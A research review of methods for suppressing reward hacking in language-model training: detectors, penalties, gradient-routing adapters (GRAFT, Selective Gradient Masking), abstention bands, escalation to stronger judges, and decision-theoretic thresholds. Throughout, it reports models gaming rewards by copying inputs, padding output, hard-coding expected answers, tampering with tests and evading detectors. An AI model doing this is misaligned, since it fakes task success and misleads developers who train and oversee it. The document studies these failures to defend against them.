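The researchers also trained SmolLM2-135M, a much smaller model, in six toy environments. In one, the task is to sort a list of numbers, but the model also earns reward for copying the list in its original order. The detector misses copies with commas or other text between the numbers. In another, the model earns reward for repeating a phrase more often than the prompt asks, and the detector misses repetitions with words in between. In each environment, hacking is rewarded on only half the prompts, and the model can learn to recognise which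 ones.

Dropping flagged answers and penalising them both left high rates of undetectable hacking. GRAFT had the lowest hacking rate of the methods tested and improved on the starting model's task performance, but it often performed worse on the task than a penalty did. The researchers had designed the environments so that penalties would fail, so the comparison can't show how often penalties fail in practice.

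In these experiments, the detector's output affected the reward for some answers. The anchor updates used the same environment as the main training and subtracted 2 points from the reward for flagged answers. Each step had 512 ordinary answers and 128 anchor answers, so one answer in five could be penalized.

Another test avoided this by using prompts without a loophole as anchors. The deployed model still didn't hack, even with 16 ordinary answers for every anchor answer. Penalties failed to eliminate hacking in five of the environments, even when half the answers came from these prompts. But the anchors may have produced some of GRAFT's task improvement in this test, because training on them often improves performance without GRAFT.

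The researchers also varied recall in the toy environments. The detector flagged each hack of a detectable kind with probability 1, 0.5, 0.25 or 0.1, and still missed every hack of the other kinds, so its recall across all hacks was lower than these figures. GRAFT led to less hacking than a penalty at every level, and often reduced hacking substantially even at 0.1. Its task performance was again often worse.

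### Fine-tuning a 32B model

The largest test used supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning. Ward and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on records of AI systems doing multi-step programming tasks. Half the records contained hacks, and they labelled a random 20% of those. The labelled hacks made up 10% of the data and updated only the removable adapter. Nearly all of the remaining records updated both adapters, although about 44% of them also contained hacks. A random 1%, including hacks, served as anchors.

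The GRAFT model did not hack on any of the 99 new evaluation tasks when a prompt explicitly told it to look for ways to cheat. The untrained model and a model trained on data with every hack removed each hacked on about 30%. GRAFT solved as many tasks honestly as the model trained on clean data. Without routing, the two-adapter model hacked on about 80%.

Without the prompt, the results were less clear. Most methods, including the two-adapter model without routing, led to hacking on fewer than about 5% of tasks. That model also solved more tasks than GRAFT.

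Each method had only one training run, so the differences between methods could partly reflect chance in training. Zero hacks in 99 attempts is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. The researchers chose the labelled hacks at random, so the missing labels had no pattern, unlike the errors of most real detectors.

### Three possible explanations

Hacks that the detector misses still earn full reward and update the kept adapter, but Ward and colleagues suggest three reasons the deployed model might learn little from them.

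The simplest explanation is that the model rarely samples undetectable hacks. Once it has found a detected hack that earns full reward, finding another would add little. This fits the number puzzle, where undetectable hacks never became common. It can't explain the fine-tuning result, because that dataset contained a fixed number of unlabelled hacks, or the toy environments in which the full model kept using undetectable hacks throughout training.

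Another possibility is that undetected hacks produce smaller updates. If the removable adapter has learned from detected hacks to make hacking in general more likely, the full model already gives undetected hacks a high probability and has less to learn from them. This can happen only if what the adapter learns carries over to other kinds of hack, which it sometimes does. On a hackable set of LeetCode programming problems, the model trained on number puzzles cheated on 39.6% of problems before the adapter was deleted and 9.9% after, compared with 11.5% for the starting model. It mostly wrote the expected answers into its code, a hack it could not have learned from the puzzles. But in four of five variants with less familiar prompts, the full model hacked about as often as the starting model.

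An inoculation adapter relies on this effect. Developers train it on known bad examples, freeze it, and leave it on during the rest of training. According to *inoculation adapters improve upon inoculation prompting*, these adapters suppress unwanted traits more strongly than prompts do. GRAFT outperformed an inoculation adapter in Ward and colleagues' 32B experiment. That suggests smaller updates from a fixed adapter are not the whole explanation, though the comparison again had only one run per method.

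The third explanation is absorption, in which undetected hacks strengthen features in the removable adapter instead of creating new ones in the kept adapter. The most direct evidence comes from Shilov and colleagues, who took the model they had trained with routing on English and Spanish stories, switched the routing off, and measured how strongly each new story would change each set of parameters relative to that set's size. Spanish stories mainly changed the removable parameters, and English stories mainly changed the others. However, the other parameters received updates of similar size from both languages. They conclude that update size can't fully explain why so little Spanish remained after deletion, and that the direction of the updates probably matters too.

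Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues provide indirect evidence in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026). They trained language models from scratch with a removable module for each of four subjects, including virology and cybersecurity, and labelled only half the data. Unlabelled text updated the whole model. With routing, a model whose module had been deleted performed as well on that subject as an ordinary model given 60% of a full training run. The figure for filtering was 85%, so routing removed considerably more. They attribute the difference to absorption but say that no one has yet tested that explanation directly.

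Evidence for absorption in reinforcement learning is weaker. In exploratory runs in the toy environments, Ward and colleagues did not clearly see the pattern that Shilov and colleagues had found. GRAFT's results show that routing can suppress undetected hacks but don't establish how much absorption contributes. A developer therefore can't assume that the removable adapter will absorb whatever the detector misses.

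### How GRAFT fails

Because GRAFT leaves the reward unchanged, the full model may learn to hack on every prompt. It then samples no honest solutions for training to reinforce. This happened in a harder version of the sorting task, where the model didn't learn to tell which prompts had a loophole. It tried to hack on all of them and didn't learn to sort. A penalty did slightly better because it made honest sorting worthwhile on more prompts.

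Discarding the removable adapter can also discard useful skills. Honest answers that the detector doesn't flag update both adapters, so part of what the model learns from them may be lost. Anchor updates are meant to limit this loss. Without them, task performance fell to nearly zero in two of the six toy environments and below the starting model's level in a third. The anchor environment needs to resemble the main task without having the same loophole, and such an environment may be hard to find.

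GRAFT can also leave much of the hacking in place if the detector catches the wrong kinds of hack. When the researchers swapped the detectable and undetectable hacks in three environments, the deployed model still hacked very little in two of them. In the third, an addition task that rewards padding words, it hacked at a rate of about 60%.

The paper attributes the two successes to the detector still catching a substantial share of hacks. The starting models' hacking rates fit this explanation. In the addition task, the original detector could catch about 81% of the starting model's hacks, and the swapped one only about 19%. In the other two tasks, the swapped detectors could catch about 41% and 67%.

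GRAFT often worked when the detector flagged only a random 10% of the detectable hacks. Random flags still include examples of every detectable kind, but if a detector catches 19% of hacks because it recognises only certain words, the rest never reach the removable adapter. Developers therefore can't predict from recall alone whether routing will work.

### Uncertain answers and false routing

GRAFT's gate has one threshold, so it applies the same rule to the middle and bottom zones. Answers that are clearly clean and answers the detector is unsure about all go unflagged and update both adapters at normal strength. Only the anchor answers receive the treatment reserved for clean examples, and they receive it because of their source rather than a low score.

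The experiments couldn't have tested an abstention band, because the detectors in reinforcement learning were fixed rules that returned yes or no, and the labels in fine-tuning were a random sample of known hacks. Ward and colleagues did not test a language-model judge as the detector.

They also varied how many hacks the detector missed, but not how many honest answers it flagged at random. When the detector wrongly flags an honest answer, the kept adapter doesn't train on it and the removable adapter trains on it at double strength. This doesn't push the model away from honest work as a penalty would, but it could make the removable adapter less specialised. If absorption works as proposed, unflagged honest answers might then strengthen the removable adapter too, and deleting it would remove more of the useful skill.

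With the invented gate from the first section, honest work would make up 29% of the removable adapter's flagged examples at the upper threshold and 74% at the lower one. Wong and colleagues recommended high recall when flagged examples are penalized or dropped, even if it means more false positives. Routing may need a higher threshold, because it can still work when some hacks are missed but depends on the removable adapter learning mainly from real ones. No experiment with GRAFT has tested this.

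Shilov and colleagues varied the classifier's rates of false positives and false negatives when they trained their story model from scratch. When the classifier missed some Spanish stories, routing removed more Spanish than filtering did at most combinations of error rates. Routing usually left the model worse at English than filtering did, but this gap shrank as the classifier became less accurate. False positives also hurt filtering, because the model never trains on the English stories that are wrongly flagged.

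The false positives in that experiment fell on English stories at random, so the model could still learn the same features from other stories. A detector that always flagged one honest style of solution would route every example of that style to the removable adapter, leaving the kept adapter no unflagged examples to learn it from. The deployed model could then lose the style altogether, unless the anchor answers included it.

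## Choosing what happens to uncertain examples

Penalties, dropping and GRAFT have no separate rule for uncertain examples, so a developer who adds an abstention band has to choose a fallback rule for it. Each of the five main options has a different downside depending on whether the example is clean or undesired.

| Fallback rule | Cost if the example is clean | Cost if it is undesired |
|---|---|---|
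| Ordinary training | None | The model learns the behaviour |
| Dropping | The model loses a good example | Nothing discourages the behaviour |
| Weaker intervention | A milder form of the usual harm | The behaviour may still pay |
| Escalation to a better judge | The price of the check, and some false flags | The price of the check, and some misses |
| Setting aside for later | A delay, after which the example may be out of date | Nothing discourages the behaviour in the meantime |

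### Ordinary training or dropping

Suppose a developer uses the hypothetical gate from the first section to clean a fixed dataset. Dropping only the top zone leaves hacks in 0.8% of the remaining answers. Dropping the band as well lowers this to 0.3% but removes 4,410 clean answers, 4.5% of all the clean ones.

The value of that trade depends on how much harm the remaining hacks do. Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) give some evidence in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, with reinforcement learning on maths and coding problems whose prompts leaked the solution, and stopped before hacking became dominant. They then sampled answers, kept those that earned the reward, and fine-tuned the model on some of them. They counted an answer as genuine if it stayed correct when they replaced the leaked hint with a false one.

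On the coding problems, fine-tuning on a random selection of rewarded answers lowered the share of problems the model genuinely solved from 19.6% to 15.9%, so ordinary training on a mixture of good and bad answers can leave a model worse than no further training. Fine-tuning on the detector's selection instead raised the share to 23.3%. On the maths problems, the random selection raised the share from 30.5% to 32.0%, and the detector's selection raised it to 37.1%. The detector's maths selection helped even though 12% of its answers failed the test for genuine work, slightly more than the 10% of hacks in the invented band. This was a single round of fine-tuning, though, and in reinforcement learning the same share of hacks could grow.

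Dropping examples has worked well where data is plentiful. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, dropped text that a classifier flagged as harmful information about weapons of mass destruction, then trained models from scratch on the rest. Accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities fell by 33% relative to the chance baseline, and the models kept their useful capabilities. Dropping is also a common fallback when a model trains on labels it has guessed itself, which a later section covers. The main danger of dropping is that an honest style of solution will disappear from training if the detector is always unsure about it.

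### A three-way rule: Selective Gradient Masking

Routing allows a third treatment, in which an uncertain example updates all parameters, including the removable ones. GRAFT treats every unflagged answer this way. Selective Gradient Masking (Shilov et al.) does so only for uncertain examples and has a separate rule for clean ones, which makes it the clearest three-zone rule in the literature.

The method sets aside a small part of each layer as removable. In the bilingual experiment, the removable part was one of the 32 attention heads (components that bring in information from earlier in the text) and 64 of the 2,048 neurons. The rest are the kept parameters.

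| Group | Removable parameters during processing | Parameters the example updates |
|---|---|---|
| Confidently unwanted | On | Removable only |
| Uncertain | On | All |
| Confidently wanted | Off | Kept only |

Switching off the removable parameters for the wanted examples serves the same purpose as GRAFT's anchor updates. Without examples trained this way, the kept parameters could come to depend on the ones that developers later delete.

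Selective Gradient Masking also treats unwanted examples differently from the original technique of Cloud and colleagues, which blocked the training signal at the activations. Blocking it there disturbed the gradients of other parameters and still let unwanted examples update some shared layers. Selective Gradient Masking instead computes every gradient as usual and then sets those of the kept parameters to zero. In the bilingual experiment, it removed more Spanish and preserved more English than the original technique at every share of missing labels tested.

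### How much the kept parameters learn

The bilingual model had 64 million parameters and trained on 1.2 billion tokens of children's stories in English and machine-translated Spanish. Shilov and colleagues defined a quantity called leakage to measure what the kept parameters learned from unlabelled Spanish. They trained ordinary models on all the English stories plus increasing amounts of Spanish, and recorded how well each predicted Spanish text. They used these results to find how much Spanish an ordinary model needed to predict Spanish as well as the routed model did after deletion.

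leakage = Spanish tokens an ordinary model needs for the same performance / unlabelled Spanish tokens the routed model saw

With 20% of the Spanish unlabelled, the routed model saw 144 million unlabelled tokens. After deletion, it predicted Spanish as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 tokens. The ratio of the second count to the first, called leakage, was about 0.007. For the 64-million-parameter model, leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled. Filtering has a leakage of 1 by definition, because a filtered model learns from every missed example in the ordinary way.

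These figures may be somewhat too low. Deleting parameters can make a model assign extremely low probabilities to Spanish words even if it still has some knowledge of the language. The researchers corrected for this in their other comparisons by adjusting the model's output probabilities, but not when measuring leakage.

Leakage also fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. The trend can't be attributed to model size alone, because the larger models also had more training data and their removable part stayed the same size while the rest grew. Even the largest model was far smaller than current language models.

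Low leakage came with weaker English performance. With 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, the routed model finished training about as good at English as the filtered model was after 80% of its training.

The researchers attribute the low leakage to absorption, and the gradient measurements described in the previous section partly support this. However, they took those measurements on a model trained with every Spanish story correctly labelled. The measurements show which parameters an unlabelled story would update once the removable parameters have specialised. Early in training, or with poor labels, an unlabelled story could update the removable parameters less strongly.

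An experiment by Roland and colleagues suggests that the fallback rule matters. With complete labels, their modules performed about as well as LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights trained on top of a filtered model. With half the labels missing, the modules isolated unwanted knowledge much better than the adapters did. The adapter method treated unlabelled text as clean, whereas the modular method let it update every part of the model. The designs differ in other ways too, but their results diverged when a large share of the data needed a fallback.

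### Ambiguous articles on Wikipedia

Shilov and colleagues also tried to remove knowledge of biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. They labeled each article with the one topic that Wikipedia's own classifier scored highest. Biology made up 3.7% of the text. Articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment often contain biology too, so they resemble the examples in an abstention band.

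The experiment compared three ways of handling those neighbouring subjects. A weak filter dropped only biology articles, so the model trained normally on the neighbours. A strict filter dropped the neighbours as well. Selective Gradient Masking confined updates from biology articles to the removable parameters and let 90% of all other articles, including the neighbours, update all parameters. The remaining 10%, chosen at random, served as the confidently wanted group.

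The table gives each method's compute penalty. A penalty of 38% means an ordinary model could reach the same performance with 38% less computation. The penalty should be high for biology and low for everything else.

| Subject | Weak filter | Strict filter | Selective Gradient Masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 95% | 96% | 99% |
| Neighbouring subjects | 7% | 67% | 38% |
| General knowledge | −10% | −15% | 5% |

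The filters improved general knowledge because all runs had the same computing budget, so general articles replaced the ones they removed. The paper gives routing's penalty on general knowledge as 5% in its detailed analysis and 6% elsewhere.

Dropping the ambiguous articles was not worthwhile here, because it raised the penalty on neighbouring subjects by 60 points and the penalty on biology by only one. Routing removed the most biology and did about half as much damage to neighbouring subjects as dropping the articles, but still far more than ordinary training. This is probably because some of what the model learned from medical and chemical articles went into the parameters that the researchers deleted. Updating all the parameters on an uncertain example can therefore lead to the loss of wanted knowledge when the example is clean, especially if it resembles the unwanted material.

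The researchers argue that larger models could learn a great deal from the few examples a filter misses, though they acknowledge that the biology figures are close enough that the weak filter might look like the sensible choice.

The removal was more than superficial. When the researchers retrained the models on text that was half biology, the routed model and the strictly filtered model each took 350 steps to regain the biology performance of an unfiltered model. The weakly filtered model took 325, and a model treated with a standard method for removing knowledge after training took only 50.

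All these models were trained from scratch, so the removable parameters could take in the unwanted material from the start. A pretrained model may already hold that material in other parameters. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applied the same gradient rule to a pretrained model with added removable sections. After those sections were deleted, the model still scored 68.4% on a test of hazardous knowledge, because the rule does not remove knowledge already stored in the original parameters. Adding two mechanisms for moving that knowledge lowered the score to 64.3%. A fallback rule that relies on routing can limit what a model learns next, but an existing tendency to hack may remain in the parameters that are kept.

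### The untested lower threshold

Shilov and colleagues varied the classifier's error rates on the bilingual stories. Routing's advantage over filtering in removing Spanish was greatest when the classifier caught 40–80% of the Spanish.

That experiment covers the full range of error rates for one threshold, the one that separates the unwanted group from the unlabelled group. The confidently wanted group stayed fixed at 10% of the English stories and contained no Spanish stories, so it was always correct.

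The unlabelled group was also unlike a real band because the researchers filled it at random. An unlabelled Spanish story was just as recognisably Spanish as a labelled one, so features learned from labelled stories applied to it directly. The examples in a real band have middling scores and look least like the clear cases, so absorption may work less well on them. The Wikipedia labels had more natural errors, but the researchers again split the non-biology articles at random, not by score. The experiments therefore test neither the abstention band nor the lower threshold.

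The lower threshold could matter more than the band. No one has measured leakage for hacks, but suppose for illustration that it were 0.02 for the invented gate. The 500 hacks in the band would then affect the kept parameters about as much as 10 hacks would in ordinary training. The 300 hacks below the lower threshold would have their full effect, because the removable parameters are off when the model processes them and can't absorb anything. Nearly all the harm would therefore come from examples the developer considers safe.

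Ward and colleagues warn that the harm could also grow in reinforcement learning, because rewarding hacks in updates that train only the kept adapter could make those hacks more common later in training. Their toy tasks had this risk because the penalty in those updates missed undetectable hacks, but GRAFT still had the lowest hacking rate of the methods tested.

In these experiments, the confidently wanted group was only 10% or 25% of the wanted data. A developer who uses routing may therefore be able to set a very low threshold, treating only the lowest-scoring examples as clean and leaving a wide band of uncertain ones. But the lowest-scoring examples may all be short or easy, in which case the kept parameters would get little training on harder examples without the other parameters. The experiments avoided this problem by drawing the group at random.

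### Weaker interventions

A developer could also apply a milder form of the intervention in the band, such as a smaller penalty. The break-even condition from the section on penalties gives an idea of how small it can be. The band holds 25% of the hacks and 4.5% of the clean answers. With a full penalty in the top zone, a penalty weight of v in the band, and honest attempts that succeed 35% of the time, honest work pays better when

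0.595 + v × (0.25 − 0.045) > 0.65

This gives a v of about 0.27, so roughly a quarter of the full penalty would be enough on average. It would fall on 4,410 clean answers, and those penalties would total about 1,190 times the reward for one correct solution. Raising the penalty in the top zone from 1 to 1.1 would also satisfy the condition and add only 49 to the total penalty on clean answers.

The average can hide differences between kinds of hack. If one kind always scores in the band, it only ever receives the small penalty. Leaving aside the penalties on honest work, it still earns more reward than an honest attempt until v exceeds 0.65. A mild penalty may then lower the reward for clean answers without deterring hacks. Consistent with this, a penalty weight of 0.5 in *hacktrace* left the rate of cheating almost unchanged.

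Partial routing avoids this problem because it doesn't change the reward. Roland and colleagues control how strongly they isolate a subject by choosing how often its examples update the general parameters. A developer could use a middle setting for uncertain examples, so that half of them update all parameters and half update only the removable ones. Roland and colleagues applied the setting to whole subjects, not to uncertain examples, so we don't know how well it works as a fallback.

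### Escalating to a stronger judge

Escalation is the only fallback meant to determine what an uncertain example is. Kramár and colleagues use it in their gate for deployed models. The most detailed test of escalation during training concerns human preferences rather than hacks.

A reward model predicts which of two answers people would prefer, and its predictions guide reinforcement learning. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) built one from Llama 3.1 8B using 6,766 pairs of answers. It also gives each prediction an uncertainty value, which grows with the pair's distance from the training data. Pairs whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold go to DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model that reasons at length before giving a verdict. For comparison, the researchers also sent DeepSeek-R1 the same number of pairs chosen at random.

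| Test set | Share escalated | Accuracy, most uncertain pairs | Accuracy, random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | None | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| RewardBench | 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| RewardBench | 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
| RewardBench | All | 92.3% | 92.3% |
| RM-Bench | None | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| RM-Bench | 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| RM-Bench | 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| RM-Bench | All | 88.1% | 88.1% |

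Escalating 42.5% of pairs achieved 86% of the possible gain on RewardBench, but escalating 44.1% achieved only 69% on RM-Bench, which uses differences in style to mislead reward models. Many of the reward model's mistakes on RM-Bench were confident. Xu and colleagues found only a weak correlation between uncertainty and accuracy on both sets (−0.21 and −0.23). On RewardBench's ordinary chat questions, combining the reward model and the judge gave 98.3%, compared with 95.8% for the reward model alone and 95.5% for the judge alone, so the two must have made different mistakes.

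Uncertain pairs also took the judge longer. Escalating 24.1% of RewardBench pairs took 540 seconds in total when the pairs were chosen for uncertainty and 361 seconds when they were chosen at random. Judging every pair took 1,113 seconds.

The benefit was much smaller in the models trained with these rewards. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult questions, the trained model beat GPT-4's answers 28.1% of the time without escalation. It won 29.8% of the time with 18.3% of pairs escalated, and 28.5% with about the same number escalated at random. The margins of error were around two points either way, so these results don't establish that escalation produced a better model.

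Xu and colleagues escalate unfamiliar pairs rather than close calls. They reason that a close call often reflects real variation in people's preferences, which a stronger judge can't remove. Hack detection is different because there is usually a fact about whether an answer tampered with the tests, so a stronger judge may well be able to settle cases with middling scores. A measure of unfamiliarity would still be useful alongside the band, since a new kind of hack could be unlike anything in the detector's training data and get a low score.

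Escalation looks practical for the invented gate, because the band holds 4,910 answers, or about 13 in each training step of 256. If the judge did as well on them as Qwen3 235B did on coding answers in general, with a recall of 67% and a false-positive rate of 3.5%, it would catch 335 of the band's 500 hacks and wrongly flag about 154 clean answers. Penalising the flagged answers along with the top zone would bring the gate's recall minus its false-positive rate to 0.76, above the 0.65 needed to make hacking unprofitable. Penalising the whole band would bring it to 0.80, but would also penalise 4,410 clean answers. The real judge would probably do worse, because the band contains the harder cases, and the model could learn to fool the judge as well as the detector.

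People could replace the judge, but reviewing the answers in the band at two minutes each would take them about 164 hours. That is practical for a fixed dataset but hardly practical for reinforcement learning, where each training step would have to wait for their verdicts.

Xu and colleagues suggest adjusting the threshold during training so that requests stay within the judge's capacity. The risk in hack detection is that this would narrow the band when uncertain answers became more common, which may be just when the model has found a new hack. Some statistical methods instead choose the threshold to guarantee a limit on errors, as the section on testing thresholds explains.

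### When the judge is unsure too

Escalation needs a second fallback for cases the judge can't decide. Xu and colleagues let their judge declare a tie, which sets the estimated difference between the two answers to zero, so the pair favours neither. The equivalent in hack detection might be to drop the answer.

Wang and colleagues also let their judge abstain, but they have no fallback rule for the answers it abstains on. Their detector works out how training on each answer would change a small set of weights, and sorts the answers into two clusters by the direction of that change. A judge, GPT-5.3, then labels the 16 answers nearest the centre of each cluster as "hack", "non-hack" or "unclear". The cluster with the larger share of "non-hack" verdicts is treated as the clean one, so an "unclear" verdict appears to count the same as "hack". The detector then scores every answer, including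 those labelled "unclear", by its distance from the two centres.

The judge was overconfident even though it could answer "unclear". On the coding problems, it labelled 94–100% of its sample from the clean cluster as genuine, whereas the test with false hints put the genuine share at 55–59%. Part of the gap may arise because answers near the cluster's centre are cleaner than the rest, but the researchers also conclude that the judge overestimates genuine work. A developer who relies on a judge's abstentions should first check them against answers whose true label is known.

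### Setting examples aside

With a fixed dataset, a developer can store the uncertain examples, label them when time allows, and add the clean ones to a later round of training. Until then, storing them has the same effect on the model as dropping them.

Delay is a bigger problem in reinforcement learning, because the stored answers come from an earlier version of the model. By the time someone has labelled them, the model may no longer produce anything similar. The labels are still useful for retraining the detector, since they cover the cases where it is least certain. Xu and colleagues proposed sending their most uncertain pairs to people and retraining the reward model on the results, but did not try it.

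Routing gives another reason to delay training on uncertain examples. If absorption begins only once the removable parameters have specialised, these examples do the most harm early in training. A developer could train on the confident cases first and add the uncertain ones later, though none of the routing experiments described here tested that order.

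## Placing the two thresholds from the costs of error

The less harm the fallback rule does compared with a mistake, the wider the abstention band should be. A fallback that is almost as bad as a mistake is hardly worth using at all. Statistical decision theory gives formulas for both thresholds based on this comparison.

### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow published the basic formula in 1957 in work on character recognition. It assigns a loss of 0 to a correct verdict, 1 to a wrong one, and a fixed amount c to abstaining. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee et al., 2021) gives the rule that follows, which is to choose the most likely class if its probability is above 1 − c and abstain otherwise. A class with probability q is wrong with probability 1 − q, so choosing it has an expected loss of 1 − q, and abstaining has a lower loss when 1 − q exceeds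 c.

For a yes-or-no question, the rule has two thresholds. If p is the probability that an example is undesired, the gate should:

- flag the example if p is above 1 − c
- treat it as clean if p is below c
- abstain if p is in between.

If the cost of abstaining is c = 0.2, the thresholds are 0.8 and 0.2. This cost has to be below 0.5, because choosing the likelier of two classes is wrong at most half the time.

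Chow's band is always centred on 0.5 because his rule gives both kinds of error equal weight. Equal weights rarely suit a training gate, where a wrong intervention and a missed case do different kinds of harm.

### Unequal costs

Let A be the cost of a wrong intervention, B the cost of a missed case and F the cost of the fallback, which for now is the same for clean and undesired examples. The average cost of each action is:

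intervene: (1 − p) × A

treat as clean: p × B

fallback: F

Intervening costs no more than the fallback when (1 − p) × A ≤ F, which gives the upper threshold:

p ≥ 1 − F/A

Treating the example as clean costs no more than the fallback when p × B ≤ F, which gives the lower threshold:

p ≤ F/B

Without a fallback, the gate should intervene whenever p exceeds A/(A + B). At that threshold, both verdicts have an expected cost of AB/(A + B), and at every other probability the better verdict has a lower expected cost. If a fallback costs AB/(A + B) or more, it never reduces the expected cost, so there should be no band. If A and B are both 1, the formulas reduce to Chow's rule.

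Suppose a wrong intervention has cost A = 1, a missed case has cost B = 4, and the fallback costs 0.3. The upper threshold is then 0.70 and the lower is 0.075. Without a fallback, the single threshold would be 0.20. A band is worthwhile as long as the fallback costs less than 0.8. The thresholds depend only on the ratios between the three costs.

The table applies these costs to the invented gate from the first section, with its 100,000 answers and 2,000 hacks. It shows the total cost of each action in each zone.

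| Zone | Share that are hacks | Intervene | Treat as clean | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 71% | 490 | 4,800 | 507 |
| Middle | 10% | 4,410 | 2,000 | 1,473 |
| Bottom | 0.3% | 93,100 | 1,200 | 28,020 |

The three-zone rule picks the lowest-cost action in every row, for a total of 3,163. Intervening on the top zone and treating everything else as clean would bring the total to 3,690, and intervening on the top two zones would bring it to 6,100. The band lowers the total by about 14% compared with the better single threshold. This advantage disappears if the fallback's cost exceeds about 0.41, because ordinary training would then have a lower total cost across the middle zone.

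In the top zone, intervening beats the fallback by only 17 units. On average, answers in this zone have a 71% chance of being hacks, just above the 70% threshold, so the lowest-scoring ones probably fall below the threshold and belong in the band. Because the thresholds apply to each answer rather than to a zone's average, a developer who wants an upper threshold of 70% should find the score at which 70% of answers are hacks. That score is higher than the cutoff above which 70% of all answers are hacks.

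In *An Optimal Reject Rule for Binary Classifiers*, Tortorella (2000) tested thresholds of this kind on a neural network that predicted diabetes from medical records. Abstaining cost 12.5 throughout, while a correct diagnosis of diabetes was worth 50 and a correct all-clear 25. When a missed case of diabetes cost 50 and a false alarm 25, abstaining was never the best choice. Doubling both error costs made it the best choice for scores between 0.20 and 0.25. Doubling them again widened this band to 0.10–0.70, and a third doubling widened it to 0.10–0.90. With the widest band, the classifier abstained on 70% of the people with diabetes and 57% of those without it.

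### A fallback whose cost depends on the truth

A fixed cost suits a fallback such as human review, where the main expense is the reviewer's time. Most fallbacks do different amounts of harm to clean and undesired examples. Let b be the fallback's cost for a clean example, and let L be the fraction of a missed case's harm that remains when an undesired example gets the fallback. The fallback's average cost is then:

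(1 − p) × b + p × L × B

Comparing this with the other two actions gives thresholds in terms of the odds, p/(1 − p). The gate should intervene if the odds are at least

(A − b) / (L × B)

and treat the example as clean if they are at most

b / ((1 − L) × B)

Yao's theory of three-way decisions gives the general formula, with a separate loss for each action in each state. *CATWAY* applies it to robots. Executing an unsafe instruction costs 20, refusing a clear one costs 4, and asking a question costs 1 if the instruction is clear and 2 if it is unsafe. If every instruction is either clear or unsafe, the robot should execute when the probability that the instruction is clear is above 18/19 and refuse when it is below 2/5. The quantities b and L, and the figures that follow, apply Yao's formula to a training gate. The figures are calculated from invented costs and are not experimental results.

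With A = 1 and B = 4 again, b = 0.05 and L = 0.1 might describe routing in which uncertain examples update all the parameters and the removable parameters absorb most of the harm. The upper odds are 0.95/0.4 = 2.375, a probability of about 0.70. The lower odds are 0.05/3.6 = 0.0139, a probability of about 0.014. The upper threshold is almost the same as with a fixed cost of 0.3, but the lower one is less than a fifth as high. Sending a clean example to this fallback does so little harm that even a 2% chance of a hack justifies it.

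With these costs, the invented gate's total falls to about 2,110, of which 1,200 comes from the 300 hacks below its lower threshold. Some answers in the bottom zone likely have a hack probability above 0.014, and moving them into the band would reduce the total.

Stronger absorption means a smaller L, and it raises the upper threshold:

| Harm remaining under the fallback (L) | Lower threshold | Upper threshold |
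|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.024 | 0.32 |
| 0.1 | 0.014 | 0.70 |
| 0.02 | 0.013 | 0.92 |

When the fallback already prevents most of the harm from a hack, intervening adds little protection but still does more harm than the fallback if the answer is clean. The upper threshold should therefore be higher. The lower threshold barely changes once L is small, because it then depends almost entirely on b/B.

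The last row uses the upper end of the leakage that Shilov and colleagues measured for unlabelled Spanish stories. Taken literally, that value would move most of the invented gate's top zone into the band. But the removable parameters specialise by training on confidently flagged examples, and a very high threshold would leave few of those. L would then rise, and the threshold calculated from a small L would be wrong. A developer therefore can't choose the upper threshold and L independently.

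L may also change during training. If absorption is weak until the removable parameters have specialised, the band should start narrow and widen later. With b = 0.05, no band is worthwhile until L falls below 0.95. *Decision-theoretic rough sets based on time-dependent loss function* (Lang and Cai, 2015) derives thresholds for costs that change over time. In one example, every non-zero cost rises steadily. The paper's formulas give a band from 0.50 to 0.79 at the start, but by time 3 they put the lower threshold above the upper one, so the band has closed.

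### Which fallbacks deserve a band

The upper odds exceed the lower odds only if

b/A + L < 1

Neither the cost of a missed case nor the share of undesired examples appears in the condition. The condition compares the fallback with intervening on a random half of the examples, which would cost, on average, half of A for a clean example and half of B for an undesired one. A band isn't worth using if its fallback does no better than that.

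A weaker penalty leaves no band if its harm to clean answers and its deterrent effect shrink in the same proportion. For example, if half the usual penalty does half the usual harm to clean answers and leaves half the harm from hacks, then b/A and L are both 0.5. A milder penalty is a useful fallback only if it keeps more than a proportional share of the deterrent effect, which the half-weight penalty in *hacktrace* did not.

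Escalating to a stronger judge passes this test easily. Suppose a check costs 0.01 and the judge again has a recall of 67% and a false-positive rate of 3.5%. If the gate intervenes whenever the judge flags an answer, a clean answer costs 0.01 + 0.035 = 0.045 on average and a hack costs 0.01 + 0.33 × 4 = 1.33. The thresholds are then about 0.017 and 0.42. Above 0.42 the gate should intervene without consulting the judge, because the judge would miss about a third of the hacks. As before, these figures are probably too favourable to the judge.

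### When developers cannot name the costs

Costs are often hard to specify, and Rabanser (2025) warns in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* that wrong costs skew the thresholds. A developer may not know how many honest answers are worth losing to avoid one hack. The developer can instead replace the cost of abstaining with a target, either by setting a required coverage and minimising selective risk, or by setting a permitted selective risk and maximising coverage. When the two kinds of error have unequal costs, selective risk is the average loss per verdict instead of the error rate.

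Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023), in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*, proved that these two models and the cost-based one lead to the same kind of strategy. The classifier makes the best available verdict on each example and abstains when that verdict's expected loss is above a cutoff. When the loss equals the cutoff, it may have to abstain at random to meet the target exactly. Setting a coverage target therefore amounts to setting a cost for abstaining. A developer who finds that 95% coverage implies F = 0.7 can then check whether that is a realistic cost for the fallback.

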